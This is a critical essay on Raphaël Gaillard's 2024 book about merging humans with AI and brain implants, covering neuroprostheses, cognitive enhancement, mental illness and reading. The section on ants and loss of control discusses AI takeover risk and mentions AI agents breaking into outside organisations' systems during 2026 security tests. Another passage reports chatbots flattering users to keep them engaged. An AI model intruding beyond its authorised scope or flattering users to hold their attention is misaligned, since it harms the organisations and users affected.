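# Raphaël Gaillard's "L'Homme augmenté" (2024): its claims and its reception

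## The book, its author and the idea of hybridisation

*L'Homme augmenté. Futurs de nos cerveaux* ("Augmented Humanity: The Future of Our Brains") is an essay by the French psychiatrist and neuroscientist Raphaël Gaillard. The Paris publisher Grasset published it in January 2024, just over a year after the release of ChatGPT. Gaillard argues that people will merge with artificial intelligence (AI) and with devices connected to the brain, and that this matters more than any contest between humans and machines. He expects the merger to cause more mental illness, and he thinks reading and writing are the best preparation for it. He calls this process *hybridation* (hybridisation). The historian Pascal Ory called it the master word of the book in his speech welcoming Gaillard into the Académie française (*Réponse de M. Pascal Ory au discours de M. Raphaël Gaillard*).

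### The author

Gaillard, born in Paris in 1976, is a professor of psychiatry and heads the university psychiatry department at Sainte-Anne hospital in Paris, which by Ory's figures has 190 beds and treats about 12,000 patients a year. He studied at the École normale supérieure, one of the most selective colleges in France, on a narrow track combining biology and chemistry. He chose psychiatry only after two years as a junior doctor in infectious diseases, intensive care and the ambulance service. Lionel Naccache supervised both his medical thesis and his doctorate in neuroscience, which he finished in 2007, according to the doctors' newspaper Le Quotidien du Médecin. The Académie française, the body that oversees the French language, elected him three months after the book appeared.

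Gaillard has done research related to two of the essay's subjects, reading and mind-altering drugs, but has no comparable record in building AI systems or brain implants. According to Ory, he published work in 2006 on the part of the left hemisphere that recognises written words, and on how a word's meaning can reach the brain's emotional regions without the reader being aware of it. Later, as a postdoctoral researcher at Cambridge, he studied ketamine, an anaesthetic that psychiatrists also use to treat depression.

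Gaillard's first book, *Un coup de hache dans la tête* ("An axe blow to the head"), is about madness and creativity. Its title comes from a phrase Diderot used about great artists, according to the former Swiss minister Pascal Couchepin in *Pascal Couchepin's reading* (2022). In Ory's account, Gaillard concludes that madness and creativity are distinct but related, since the capacities that let people invent things also expose them to mental disorder. Gaillard applies that idea to technology in *L'Homme augmenté*.

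### The three parts

The library record for Gaillard's *L'homme augmenté* (2024) lists 347 pages. A review, also titled *L'Homme augmenté* (2024), in the French futures studies journal *Futuribles* lists 352 and describes the book's structure.

Part one, the longest, is about what technology makes possible. Gaillard begins with implants that restore movement, speech or memory to patients, then turns to stimulants, psychedelic drugs and the control of sleep. Part two is about what all this may do to us. It covers the cost of the devices, what happens to people whose implant maker goes bankrupt, the fear that the machine will take over its wearer, and the prospect of an epidemic of mental disorders. Part three is about how to prepare, and in it Gaillard proposes that humanity has already been through one great hybridisation, with the book.

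According to Ory, what Gaillard calls his central hypothesis appears around page 245, some seventy per cent of the way through the text. The references change at the same point, from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Elon Musk's company Neuralink to Flaubert and Don Quixote.

### What hybridisation means

Gaillard uses the word "hybridisation" to describe people taking a technology into their way of thinking or their bodies and changing as a result. He outlined the idea to Cathy Premer in *Moins on est connectés après l'avoir été, mieux on se sent…*, an interview for a magazine in the Swiss resort of Crans-Montana. He told her that humans transform themselves when they invent a technology, and gave the wheel as an example.

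Gaillard distinguishes strong hybridisation, which uses brain implants, from weak hybridisation, which uses devices outside the body, such as the smartphone. His example of the strong form is a person with paralysis in all four limbs who writes on a screen by thought alone. The distinction is slightly imprecise, because he also counts restored hearing as strong hybridisation, although the usual device for that, the cochlear implant, sits in the inner ear and stimulates the auditory nerve.

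The writing example depends on a brain-machine interface, a system that records or stimulates brain activity and links it to a computer or a prosthesis. Electrodes pick up the electrical signals of nerve cells while the patient tries to move a hand or form a letter. A program learns which pattern of signals goes with which attempt, and can then translate new patterns into cursor movements or text. Other interfaces send current into the nervous system, for instance to produce a sensation. *Les neuroprothèses pour l'humain*, an article by Fourneret, Hébert and Yvert, places such devices between therapy and augmentation in its subtitle. Gaillard's interest in them lies there too, as he sees one continuous path from repairing a patient to raising a healthy person's abilities above normal.

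The most important technology for the weak form of hybridisation today is the large language model, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT. Developers first train the model to predict text. They give it passages from a very large collection of writing, have it estimate what comes next, and adjust its internal settings so that it assigns a higher probability to the actual continuation. After a vast number of repetitions, the model can produce fluent text on almost any subject, and further training turns it into an assistant that answers questions. Using one requires no surgery, and in Gaillard's terms a student who drafts every essay with a chatbot is already a hybrid.

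### Merging instead of competing

Grasset's summary of the book, preserved in the library record, lays out the reasoning in order. The announcement of a lecture that Gaillard gave in Paris a year later, SCAI's *The augmented man* (2025), has most of it almost word for word. With the point about tools from the Premer interview added, it runs like this:

1. Engineers created AI by imitating the brain, so the new intelligence has every reason to combine with ours.
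2. Humans and their technologies have never been separable, and each major invention has changed the people who used it.
3. We will therefore use AI as we use our phones, everywhere and all the time, and may eventually take it into our bodies.
4. The task is to make this hybridisation succeed. Trying to outcompete AI is the wrong task.

The history behind the opening claim is sound. Large language models run on artificial neural networks, which consist of simple units that add up incoming signals and pass on a result, and the pioneers of the field took the idea from nerve cells. It is much less clear why this origin should lead to AI being combined with humans. A brain-machine interface needs a reliable statistical link between nerve signals and intentions, and it would work equally well with software that didn't resemble a brain. Gaillard's own example of weak hybridisation is the smartphone,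 which wasn't modelled on the brain.

His point about tools is stronger, but partly because his concept of hybridisation is so broad. It covers the wheel, the book, the phone and the brain implant, so it is easy to confirm. If carrying a connected phone is enough, the forecast that humans will hybridise with AI had already come true when Gaillard published it. The forecast is risky only if it means strong hybridisation in healthy people. The long history of tools outside the body gives little guidance about that, because none of those tools required brain surgery.

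Gaillard does not deny that AI will compete with people. The publisher's summary begins with the observation that AI is about to replace us in many functions, and he told Premer that AI would disrupt the labour market. He considers transformation a larger issue than replacement, though. That judgement is defensible, but both can happen to the same person. A translator may take AI fully into her way of working and still lose her job to it. Learning to merge well with AI would not settle who gets paid or who is in charge.

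### Augmentation as a defence: Musk and Alexandre

Others had proposed merging humans with machines because of the rivalry between them that Gaillard plays down. Ory notes that Elon Musk is the first person Gaillard cites after his introduction. Musk founded Neuralink to develop a brain-machine interface, arguing, according to Futuribles, that nothing else would save humans from domination by machines. The Tunisian business magazine L'Économiste maghrébin (2019) had already reported Musk's fear that people would lose control of machines and that their own mental abilities would decline as AI improved. He wanted to expand the brain's abilities in response. In *L'humain augmenté*, an article in the magazine of the French research institute Inserm, Rozenbaum (2024) reported that Neuralink had announced its first implant in a quadriplegic patient, but treated Musk's hopes of boosting memory or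 uploading thought as fantasy.

Laurent Alexandre, a urological surgeon, entrepreneur and columnist, made the best-known French version of the argument in *La Guerre des intelligences* ("The War of Intelligences"), published in 2017, with a new edition for the age of ChatGPT in 2023. The neuroradiologist Luc Picard (2018) reported in *La Guerre des Intelligences*, a review of the first edition, that Alexandre feared the IQ a person needs to remain competitive with AI would climb steeply from the 2030s. He foresaw humanity dividing into a group with very high intelligence and another that would be considered deficient by comparison. His remedy was to spread biological intelligence as widely as industry spreads artificial intelligence, and a reviewer for Agence Europe noted that Alexandre thought this would require implants. He keeps this position in the later edition, and a heading in its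 Brazilian translation, *A guerra das inteligências na era do ChatGPT* (Alexandre, 2024), presents neuro-augmentation as the vaccine of the twenty-first century.

Like both men, Gaillard thinks the technology that repairs patients will go on to augment healthy people. According to the Futuribles review, he also grants that some people will reach new heights through it, which the reviewer reads as a point in Musk's favour. But Gaillard disagrees with both men about how far augmentation can go. Repairs engage only part of the brain, so he expects a healthy person to gain in one focused respect. If he is right, Musk's defence looks weak, because an implant that sharpens one faculty would not let anyone keep up with a machine that is improving at everything. Gaillard also considers methods other than implants, and the reviewer stresses that the book includes sleep and altered states of consciousness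 as ways to greater creativity.

Gaillard and Alexandre disagree outright about cost. Alexandre told the Revue Politique et Parlementaire that AI would overtake the human brain within one to two thousand days, that this would push parents to accept implants for their children, and that access would not be a problem because the price would fall as mobile phone prices had. Gaillard expects difficulty and expense to restrict the interfaces to very few people, which could lead to social disorder. Gaillard probably has the stronger argument. Alexandre relies on Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, but an implant also requires an operating theatre, a surgical team and years of follow-up, whose costs have never fallen at anything like that rate.

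Gaillard, however, worried more about mental illness than about money. An opinion piece in *Le Quotidien du Médecin*, written soon after the first edition of Alexandre's book, treated Neuralink and *La Guerre des intelligences* as responses to competition from AI. It predicted that a split between rich and poor would foreshadow a deeper one, between people who can bear augmentation and people whom it makes mentally ill. One of its two authors was a professor of psychiatry at Paris Descartes and head of a department at Sainte-Anne. The contributors' list in a book by Falissard, Gaillard and Houdé gives the same posts for Gaillard, so he is very probably that author. If so, he raised the psychiatric objection to Musk and Alexandre years before *L'Homme augmenté*, and before ChatGPT.

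Gaillard differs most sharply from Alexandre on school. Picard reports that Alexandre calls school an obsolete technology because he believes that genes determine most of a person's intelligence before birth. Gaillard puts reading, the oldest thing schools teach, at the centre of his preparation for AI. In his own interview with Le Quotidien du Médecin, he also warned of a disembodied drift towards transhumanism, the movement that wants to take humans beyond their biological limits, and asked doctors to keep technical progress inside a humanist project. Alexandre's prediction of war is still not wholly opposed to Gaillard's prediction of merging, because Alexandre proposes measuring people by how well they complement AI, which is close to asking how well they hybridise. The two men had the chance to debate their views in December 2024 as guests on LCP's *L'homme machine* (2024), a parliamentary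 television programme about the merging of humans and machines.

### Ants, and the fear of losing control

Gaillard can drop the language of rivalry only if AI is not the sort of thing that takes over. He addresses this question in part two through the fear that an implant might end up governing the person who wears it. Futuribles calls this fear machine parasitism and traces it mainly to science fiction. According to its reviewer, Gaillard answers that AI is an emergent property that does not know what it is doing, like ants searching for food.

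An emergent property belongs to a whole but to none of its parts. Foraging ants, for example, leave scent trails. Ants on a short route to food return sooner, so their trail grows stronger and more ants follow it. The colony ends up using an efficient path that no single ant has worked out. Gaillard seems to think that an AI system is similar, in that a great many simple operations add up to intelligent behaviour and there is nobody inside who could form a plan to seize control.

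The reviewer finds this clever, and it does count against the film version of the danger, in which a machine wakes up and resents its makers. But a system can cause harm, or even take control of a body, without understanding itself, and ants provide a counterexample. The fungus *Ophiocordyceps* infects carpenter ants, makes them climb a plant and clamp their jaws onto it, then kills them and releases its spores. The fungus has no idea what it is doing; natural selection shaped it to produce that result. Training also shapes an AI system towards results, so whether the system is dangerous depends on what it tends to bring about and what it has access to, which is a separate question from whether it has self-knowledge.

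Events since publication support the same conclusion. In 2026, AI agents broke into the computer systems of outside organisations during security tests, and it made no difference to those organisations whether the agents understood themselves.

Gaillard's more recent remarks fit badly with the comfort he took from the ants. In November 2026 he described chatbots to the news agency AFP as permanently available systems with no other intention than to keep their users online, in an article Blick carried as *L'IA vous flatte pour monétiser votre cerveau, selon un psychiatre* (2026). He worried about emotional dependence and about people handing over their capacity to think and decide. Handing over that capacity is also a loss of control, and it can happen even if the machine doesn't know what it is doing.

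## From repaired brains to augmented brains, and the predicted cost in mental illness

Gaillard predicts that augmenting the brain will lead to more mental illness. He starts with implants, which doctors can already use to restore a lost function, and argues that the same means will raise the abilities of healthy people. He adds that mental illness is already a consequence of the human brain's power, and concludes that a more powerful brain will be more prone to it. The evidence is strongest for the existing implants and weakest for the predicted rise in mental illness.

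### Restoring a lost function

In May 2023 a French and Swiss team reported in the journal *Nature* on Gert-Jan, a 40-year-old Dutchman who had lost the use of his legs in a bicycle accident. According to CHUV, the Lausanne university hospital that took part in the trial, implants in his head and spine allowed him to stand, walk and climb stairs. Gaillard's book begins with repairs of this kind.

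The accident had damaged the spinal cord, but Gert-Jan's brain could still produce the signals for walking and his leg muscles could still respond. The device carries the signals past the injury. Two implants, one on each side of the head, rest on the surface of the brain over the area that controls the legs, and each has 64 electrodes that pick up the activity of the nerve cells below. AI software works out the intended movement from these recordings, and a portable unit relays it to a stimulator. Medical Xpress (2023) described the unit as small enough for a walker or a backpack, and Le Quotidien du Pharmacien reported that the stimulator's electrodes cover about five centimetres of the spinal cord. Pulses of current from these electrodes excite the nerve roots that activate the leg muscles.

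The software first had to learn to recognize Gert-Jan's attempts to walk. The team connected his brain implants to a simulation and had him think about walking, and within two days he controlled a virtual figure, according to Le Quotidien du Médecin. After months of training he could also walk on crutches with the device switched off, so part of the benefit came from exercising connections that had survived the accident. A trial with one patient cannot show how many others would do as well. A 46-year-old Swiss man who had lost the use of his arms has since been treated with the same approach. Balance is not a problem in his case, but Le Quotidien du Médecin noted that the hand is difficult to control because many small muscles have to act at once.

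Implants that produce text differ mainly in the last step. A team at the University of California, Davis, placed 256 electrodes in the speech area of the brain of a man whose motor neurone disease had made him very hard to understand. As he tries to talk, a program estimates which speech sounds he is attempting, and a language model turns them into likely words. In 2024 the team reported that about 97 per cent of the words were correct, with a vocabulary of 125,000. In 2025 it reported a version that produces a synthetic voice almost immediately, without first producing text.

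All this rests on decades of work. The Agence de la biomédecine's *La lettre de la biomédecine* reports that more than thirty years have passed since surgeons first treated Parkinson's disease with electrodes deep in the brain, and twenty since a person paralysed in all four limbs first controlled software and a robotic hand through electrodes in the cortex, the brain's outer layer. In *Implants cérébraux*, an article for the right-wing French site Boulevard Voltaire, Dousse (2026) called the present competition a frantic race. But the people who receive these implants have been patients, most of them severely paralysed.

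### From repair to augmentation

Gaillard told Premer that the same technology can repair and augment. In *Le transhumanisme est-il l'avenir de la psychiatrie?*, an essay addressed to fellow doctors, Godfroid (2020) also called the border between correcting a deficiency and improving normal capacities a thin one. For the devices just described, the gap between the two looks wide. Gert-Jan's implants replace a link that is faster and more precise in a healthy person. The Davis patient conversed at about 32 words a minute, roughly a fifth of the speed of ordinary speech. Rozenbaum adds that more invasive devices give more precise information but raise more fear of side effects. A healthy person who can use a keyboard has little reason to accept that trade-off, though a paralysed patient may well do so.

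Memory stimulation is better evidence for Gaillard's argument. In 2018 a team from Wake Forest University and the University of Southern California worked with epilepsy patients who already had electrodes in the hippocampus, a region essential for forming memories. They recorded the firing patterns that occurred when patients memorised something successfully, then stimulated the region with those patterns during new memory tasks. Performance rose by about 35 per cent. However, epilepsy often damages memory, so even here the stimulation may have repaired memory rather than augmented it.

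The result also fits the limit Gaillard sets on augmentation. He does not expect an implant to improve a healthy person's mind as a whole, and the patients improved at one kind of task.

Strengthening a brain function is also not always an improvement. The CCNE, France's national ethics committee, pointed out that a person may think and feel better with less anxiety, or when a traumatic memory has weakened. Gaillard's survey includes the forgetting of unpleasant memories, which fits the committee's point better than the word "augmented". Someone must also decide what counts as better. Bernard Bioulac, who coordinates a French study group on brain-machine interfaces, supports implants that replace, restore or repair. He reminded Le Quotidien du Médecin that between the 1950s and the 1970s the psychiatrist Robert Heath claimed to cure schizophrenia by stimulating the brain's reward system,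 and to have turned a homosexual man heterosexual.

Gaillard also moves from repair to augmentation when he discusses drugs. He treats coffee, tea, cocaine, amphetamines and Ritalin as forms of cognitive doping, and warns of their risks. According to Medizinonline, interest shifted in the early 2000s from antidepressants, which were supposed to free people from shyness, to stimulants, which were supposed to make them think better. The results for healthy people are poor. In 2023 Elizabeth Bowman and colleagues gave 40 healthy volunteers Ritalin, dextroamphetamine, modafinil or a placebo, and asked them to choose the most valuable set of objects that would fit within a weight limit. The volunteers worked longer and moved more objects when they were on the drugs, but made worse choices.

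The reviewer for Futuribles was surprised by how much attention Gaillard gives to psychedelics. Gaillard considers psilocybin, the active substance in hallucinogenic mushrooms, and ketamine useful against deep depression, and thinks they offer a way to study consciousness. Some of his fellow psychiatrists are very optimistic. In What's Up Doc's *Dr Caroline Depuydt, psychiatre* (2026), a Brussels psychiatrist with a new book on the promise of psychedelics estimated that they bring half of depressed patients into full remission. Such figures are uncertain, because people in psychedelic trials can usually tell whether they have received the drug, and their expectations affect how they feel. Even if the drugs work that well, relieving depression repairs the brain rather than augmenting it.

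Gaillard's own research also gives a reason for caution. He and Valentin Wyart, of the École normale supérieure, directed a study of ketamine, which temporarily blocks communication between certain neurons. According to Ory, the drug led people to adopt beliefs and favour information that confirmed those beliefs over information that contradicted them.

Sleep is the gentlest of his methods. Le Quotidien du Médecin reported that Célia Lacaux and Delphine Oudiette, researchers in Paris, tested a story that Thomas Edison napped with a metal ball in his hand so that the noise of its fall would wake him with new ideas. Their volunteers worked on number problems with a hidden shortcut, then rested in the dark holding an object. Those who briefly entered the lightest stage of sleep found the shortcut far more often than those who stayed awake, but the advantage disappeared in those who slept more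 deeply. This is real augmentation of healthy people, at least on one puzzle, but it doesn't involve hybridisation, since the only equipment is a handheld object.

### Mental illness as the price of a powerful brain

An opinion piece that Le Quotidien du Médecin published soon after the first edition of *La Guerre des intelligences* already contains all of Gaillard's reasoning about illness. Gaillard was very probably one of its two authors, and a pun he used elsewhere makes this even more likely. The French verb *supporter* means both to hold up and to bear, and the piece says that the brain holds up the whole human edifice but sometimes cannot bear itself. Gaillard used the same pun in his 2024 interview with the same newspaper, where he called mental disorders the bugs of a very complex brain, and Ory quotes the pun from *L'Homme augmenté*.

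According to the piece, the human brain can work with representations of things instead of the things themselves, which frees thought from the immediate surroundings. A person can think about an object that is not in the room and imagine endless variations of it. But if the representations drift even slightly, she may lose the ability to tell them from the reality she shares with other people, and then she hallucinates or becomes delusional. On this view, everyone who has the ability also carries the risk, so humanity cannot avoid mental illness.

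This is a plausible account of psychosis, but it explains much less about depression and anxiety, which are far more common. According to the figures Gaillard gave Premer, schizophrenia affects 1 per cent of people and bipolar disorder 2 per cent, while one person in five will go through a depression. Most people with depression know what is real. The book also describes psychiatric disorders more broadly, as imbalances between reason and emotion in a brain that has to cope with very different environments. This covers more conditions, but there is no obvious reason in it why a more powerful brain should be less balanced.

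Ory says there is experimental proof that the brain can become unable to bear itself. The closest thing to an experiment in the passages he quotes is a sentence from Gaillard's first book, where Gaillard writes that synchronisation between distant neurons makes communication solid in monkeys, whereas human neurons exchange more information less reliably. The study that best fits this sentence is *A Tradeoff in the Neural Code across Regions and Species* (Pryluk, Kfir and colleagues, 2019), but the match is an inference, and the study's neuron pairs were neighbours within one region rather than distant ones.

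The study compares two ways neurons can carry information. *The neural code of perceptual inference* explains that in an efficient code each neuron carries something different. In a robust code many neurons carry the same thing, so an error in one matters less. Pryluk and colleagues recorded 625 neurons in five macaques and 122 in seven epilepsy patients, who had electrodes in their brains to locate their seizures. The neurons were in the amygdala, which is important for emotion and responses to threat, and the cingulate cortex, which is involved in decisions and flexible learning.

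To measure efficiency, the researchers cut each recording into slices of a few thousandths of a second and wrote 1 if the neuron had fired in a slice and 0 if it had not. They grouped the digits into "words" and calculated the entropy of the words, a measure that is high when a neuron uses many different words about equally often. They then divided:

contrast entropy = measured entropy ÷ highest entropy possible at the same firing rate

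The division matters because a neuron that fires more often can carry more information. They measured robustness by how closely pairs of neurons fired together and how many words each pair shared. Human neurons were more efficient than monkey neurons in both regions, and monkey neurons were more robust. The cingulate cortex was also more efficient than the amygdala in both species.

The finding behind Gaillard's sentence is respectable but modest. Efficiency was about 90 to 98 per cent in every group, which leaves little room for a large difference between the species. Within regions, only monkey pairs showed a trade-off between efficiency and synchrony, which Pryluk and colleagues tentatively count as a human advantage. Scientific American called for plenty of further corroboration. *Efficiency and robustness in three cortical areas* (Cipollini, Londei and colleagues, 2026) provides some.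 It analysed 522 neurons from each of three areas of the prefrontal cortex in two monkeys, and found that the two areas that evolved later were more efficient and the older one was more robust.

Neither study compared people with and without a mental disorder. Pryluk and colleagues only suggest that the trade-off could contribute to human fragility, although *All Too Human*, an article from their own Weizmann Institute, extended the idea to attention deficit disorder, anxiety, depression, post-traumatic stress and even autism. The researchers' explanation of anxiety is also more complicated than Gaillard's. They propose that efficient coding helps humans learn, including things it would be better not to learn. When the amygdala stores such a lesson, the robustness of its code may make the fear general and hard to remove.

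### Does more power cost more illness?

Even if mental illness is a consequence of how the human brain evolved, it doesn't follow that technology will increase the risk. The trade-off is between robustness and efficiency in the way neurons distribute their signals. Gert-Jan's brain implants only record, and a machine he carries does the added computation, so there is no reason to expect his neurons to become more efficient and less robust. The same is true of using a chatbot. The limit Gaillard himself acknowledges also weakens his prediction, because a device that improves one function adds little to the general power that supposedly makes the mind unstable.

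If greater mental power made people more prone to illness, the ablest people should be ill most often, but studies of Swedish conscripts found that men with lower intelligence scores at around eighteen were more likely to develop schizophrenia later. Gaillard could answer with the Nordic research in his first book, which links creative work to mental disorder within families. That research gives reason to think that some creative gifts and some disorders share causes, but not that making someone more able makes them ill. In the 2024 interview, he also described writing, the largest augmentation in the history he tells, as an invention that gave each person the knowledge of all the others. He judged it a great success overall despite its casualties, so its harms seem to have been small compared with its benefits.

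Gaillard's second argument is about overload. He told Premer that the brain has hardly changed since humans were hunter-gatherers and now faces a flood of information that evolution has not prepared it for. He added that people who use AI already show mental overload and fatigue. He reported that anxiety and depressive disorders had doubled among 12- to 25-year-olds in ten years, and that in Spain young people's mental health had worsened as fast internet reached each region.

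He was careful about what this proves. To show a cause, he said, researchers need to compare an exposed group with an unexposed one that is otherwise the same, and he named diet, pollutants, climate and fear of war as other possible causes. His best evidence is that people feel better once they disconnect. Some trials in which people gave up social media found small benefits, and others found none. Information overload is a reasonable worry about phones and chatbots, but a good augmentation might reduce it.

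Some patients become manic, impulsive or apathetic after receiving deep brain stimulators for Parkinson's disease, the implants with the longest record. These effects depend largely on where the electrode sits and how strong the current is, and doctors can often reverse them by changing the settings. The disease and its drugs can cause similar symptoms. Surgeons also use deep brain stimulation to relieve severe obsessive-compulsive disorder, so an implant in the right place can reduce mental illness. Neither the harm nor the benefit depends on how much ability the device adds. Far too few people have the newer interfaces to show whether they raise the risk of mental illness. To detect a doubling of a disorder that affects one person in a hundred, researchers would have to follow thousands of people with implants.

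Gaillard's argument is stronger for drugs. High doses of amphetamines can cause psychosis, and ketamine can briefly produce similar symptoms in healthy volunteers. In these cases, trying to change the mind does push its representations away from reality, but this happens because the drug alters particular chemical signals, not because the brain has become more powerful.

The most useful part of the forecast may be its division between people who can bear augmentation and people who cannot, which was already present in the early article. In the book, according to Futuribles, those who cannot end up as zombies. Such a division can arise without an epidemic, provided that side effects fall unevenly and schools or employers come to expect augmentation. Psychedelic research already has a small version of it, since trials usually turn away people with a personal or family history of psychosis.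 Four years before the book, Godfroid similarly warned that augmentation would bring a resurgence of anxiety disorders, but that is a second prediction and adds no data.

### Unbalanced senses and abandoned implants

Gaillard worries about the high price of interfaces, and also that they will unbalance the senses, since an artificial retina would sharpen a person's sight but not their hearing. This danger seems minor, because people already live with very unequal senses, and the artificial retinas that patients have received let them see only patches of light and dark.

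His concern about implant makers that go bankrupt is much better founded. More than 350 blind people received the Argus II, an artificial retina sold by the Californian company Second Sight. The company stopped making it in 2019 and nearly went bankrupt in 2020, when it dismissed most of its staff. In 2022 the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum reported that users could no longer count on repairs, spare parts or updates. Users can take off the glasses that hold the system's camera, but removing the implant from the eye requires another operation, and leaving it there can complicate an MRI scan.

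## Reading and writing as the first hybridisation, and what AI is said to lack

Gaillard proposes books as the answer to these dangers. In what he calls the central hypothesis of *L'Homme augmenté*, writing lets people store knowledge outside their heads, and taking it back in by reading changes them. He told Le Quotidien du Médecin that books were the first external hard drive, and that to read one is to hybridise with what it contains.

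The historical claim that reading and writing were humanity's first great hybridisation needs different evidence from the claim that this experience equips people to hybridise with newer technology. The first could be true even if the second is false. Centuries of riding horses, for example, changed how people travelled but did little to prepare them for cars.

Accounts differ on how much preparation Gaillard has in mind. Grasset's summary only advises taking inspiration from writing, since writing turned out well. Ory describes something like an introductory course, which might keep the second hybridisation from going astray. Futuribles goes too far in calling reading the prerequisite for all future hybridisations. Deaf babies with cochlear implants learn to hear years before they can read, and Gaillard counts restored hearing as strong hybridisation.

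### How reading changes the brain

Gaillard has himself researched the biology behind the historical claim. People have been writing for only about five thousand years, too short for evolution to have produced a brain region for reading. If skilled readers depend on one particular patch of cortex, learning to read must have repurposed it.

In 2006 Gaillard and his colleagues tested this dependence in a 46-year-old man whose epilepsy required surgery at the lower left rear of the brain. Scans had already shown that a region there becomes active when people read, but a scan cannot show whether reading depends on it. Their paper, *Direct Intracranial, fMRI, and Lesion Evidence for the Causal Role*, reports that the man read normally before the operation. Electrodes showed that the region responded quickly to words, even those shown too briefly for him to notice.

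The surgeons then removed a small part of the region. Two weeks later the man complained of difficulty reading. Scientific American's *Controversial Theory Linking Reading Ability to Specific Brain Region Gets a Boost* reports that word length had not affected his reading time before the operation, but six months later he still needed about 100 milliseconds more for each additional letter. He could still recognise faces, houses and tools.

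Marchive, Angelini and colleagues (2025) report a similar but reversible effect in *Intracerebral Electrical Stimulation of the Left Occipito-Temporal Cortex Induces Pure Alexia*. They passed a weak current through the same region in a 38-year-old woman with epilepsy, for up to ten seconds at a time. While the current was on, she could read words only slowly, letter by letter, but could still write, name objects and read numbers. They note that specialists still disagree about the region's exact function, for instance whether it handles only strings of letters or also whole words.

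These patients show that fluent reading depends on the region, but not that learning to read created the dependence. Testing that requires comparing readers with people who never learned. Stanislas Dehaene, who had been on the jury for Gaillard's doctorate, published such a comparison with colleagues in 2010. They scanned 63 Portuguese and Brazilian adults, including some who could not read and some who had learned only as adults. The better a person read, the more strongly the region responded to writing, and late learners showed the change too. Reading is therefore a hybridisation by Gaillard's definition, and a much better example than the wheel.

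The implications of this history for AI are less clear. For most of the history of writing, very few people shared in the success Gaillard sees in it. Around 1820, only about one adult in eight could read, and mass literacy required cheap printing and compulsory schools. More than half of the French were using generative AI within four years of ChatGPT's release, according to Blick, so schools have had far less time to adapt.

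Gaillard acknowledges that reading can be harmful. Flaubert's Emma Bovary imagines her life as a love story and eventually kills herself, and Don Quixote attacks windmills after reading too many romances of chivalry. Gaillard calls such cases "textually transmitted diseases", a pun he borrows from the novelist Daniel Pennac. Because both characters are fictional, they illustrate the danger but don't show how common it is. They are also awkward examples for someone who recommends reading as preparation, because both read a great deal and still mistake stories for reality.

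### From good readers to good users of AI

Futuribles reports that Gaillard applies his hypothesis to individuals by relying on a correlation between schoolchildren's progress in reading and their performance in mathematics, from which he concludes that reading makes us intelligent, whatever we read.

The correlation may arise partly because children with a good school or a strong working memory tend to do well in both reading and mathematics. Many mathematics questions are also written in sentences, so a weak reader can lose marks before reaching the calculation. To isolate the effect of reading, researchers need children who are otherwise alike. Stuart Ritchie, Timothy Bates and Robert Plomin came close in a 2015 study that followed 1,890 pairs of identical twins from age 7 to 16. The twin who read better early on tended to score higher on later intelligence tests, and the advantage was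 not limited to verbal ability. This supports Gaillard better than the correlation with mathematics does, although an illness or a bad teacher could still have lowered both the reading and the intelligence scores of one twin.

Even if reading raises intelligence, Gaillard still has to show that good readers cope better with AI. Researchers could test this directly by giving strong and weak readers the same chatbot and measuring how much each group learns with and without it.

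His other argument is based on AI. In the interview, he said ChatGPT became intelligent by reading millions of pages, though it might have done so by looking at millions of images instead. He called this the most powerful demonstration yet of what reading does to a brain.

Most of what the first ChatGPT could do came from text. A language model starts with random settings, so almost everything it can do has to come from training, whereas a child who opens her first book can already talk, recognise faces and guess what other people want. The model also needs far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime. Its dependence on text is therefore weak evidence about how much of human intelligence comes from books, and adults who never learned to read are good evidence that much of it does not.

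The analogy has also become less accurate as training methods have changed. Developers already trained the first ChatGPT further to give the kind of answers that people had rated highly. Later models learned from images as well. Since 2024 developers have also relied heavily on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a problem many times and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported using this method on a model that had already learned from text. The model's score on a difficult American mathematics competition for schools rose from about 16 to 71 per cent, with no new worked solutions to imitate. Such models still get their breadth from text, but like pupils they also need practice.

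### Plato and Stiegler on the cost of writing things down

People have argued since antiquity about what writing does to the mind. In Plato's *Phaedrus*, Socrates tells a story in which the Egyptian god Theuth offers King Thamus the invention of writing as a drug for memory and wisdom. The king answers that writing will weaken memory, because people will rely on marks outside themselves instead of exercising it, and that people who have read a lot without understanding it will seem wise.

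Futuribles traces Gaillard's historical claim to this dialogue. In its account, people free their memory by putting knowledge into writing, which lets their brains do other things. That is a reasonable description of what happened, but Thamus does not hold this view, and Theuth does not quite hold it either, since he promises that writing will improve memory rather than relieve it. Gaillard keeps Plato's observation that writing moves knowledge out of the head but, unlike Thamus, considers this a benefit.

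The French philosopher Bernard Stiegler, who died in 2020, thought writing was both a remedy and a poison. Plato calls the writing that Theuth offers a *pharmakon*, which can mean either, and Stiegler applied the word to technology in general. Writing lets people go back over an argument line by line, which helped make geometry, law and philosophy possible, but it also lets them repeat things they have not understood. Stiegler thought the poison never disappears, and that a society has to develop practices, such as schooling, that bring out the remedy.

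Gaillard also admits the harm, but treats it more as the casualties of a successful venture. If writing simply turned out well, its history is a reason for optimism about AI. But Stiegler's view suggests that writing turned out well only where people built schools and taught everyone to use it, in which case its history gives no assurance about AI unless somebody does the equivalent work.

Anne Alombert, a philosopher who worked with Stiegler, made a related point about chatbots in a discussion published by La Grande Conversation (2026). She cited MIT researchers who had warned that people build up a "cognitive debt" when they hand over the work of expressing themselves. In their experiment, 54 volunteers wrote essays with ChatGPT, with a search engine or with no help. The review *From Superficial Outputs to Superficial Learning* (2025) reports that those who had used ChatGPT found it much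 harder to quote from their own essays, which is close to what Thamus feared. However, the sample was small, and people can be expected to remember less of a text they did not fully compose.

### Does using AI weaken learning?

Gaillard has moved closer to Thamus's view since the book. In November 2026 he told AFP that people do not acquire the skills they delegate. Studies larger than MIT's partly support him.

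*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) describes two experiments in which online volunteers solved fraction problems. In the second, more careful experiment, 585 people first solved a few easy problems alone. About half of them could then use the chatbot GPT-5 for the next eleven problems, and everyone did three more without it. The AI group solved 71 per cent of the last three, against 77 per cent for the others. The first experiment had shown a wider gap, 57 against 74 per cent, but its results were less reliable because the researchers had excluded people who solved too few problems, and weak solvers in the AI group could avoid exclusion by copying answers.

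How people used the chatbot seems to have mattered. In the second experiment, the 61 per cent of the AI group who said they had mainly asked for answers solved 65 per cent of the final problems. Those who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76 per cent, about the same as people without AI. But participants chose how to use the chatbot, and those who asked for answers may have been less motivated. The experiment is also weak evidence of lasting harm, because the session lasted only about fifteen minutes and nobody earned more for correct answers.

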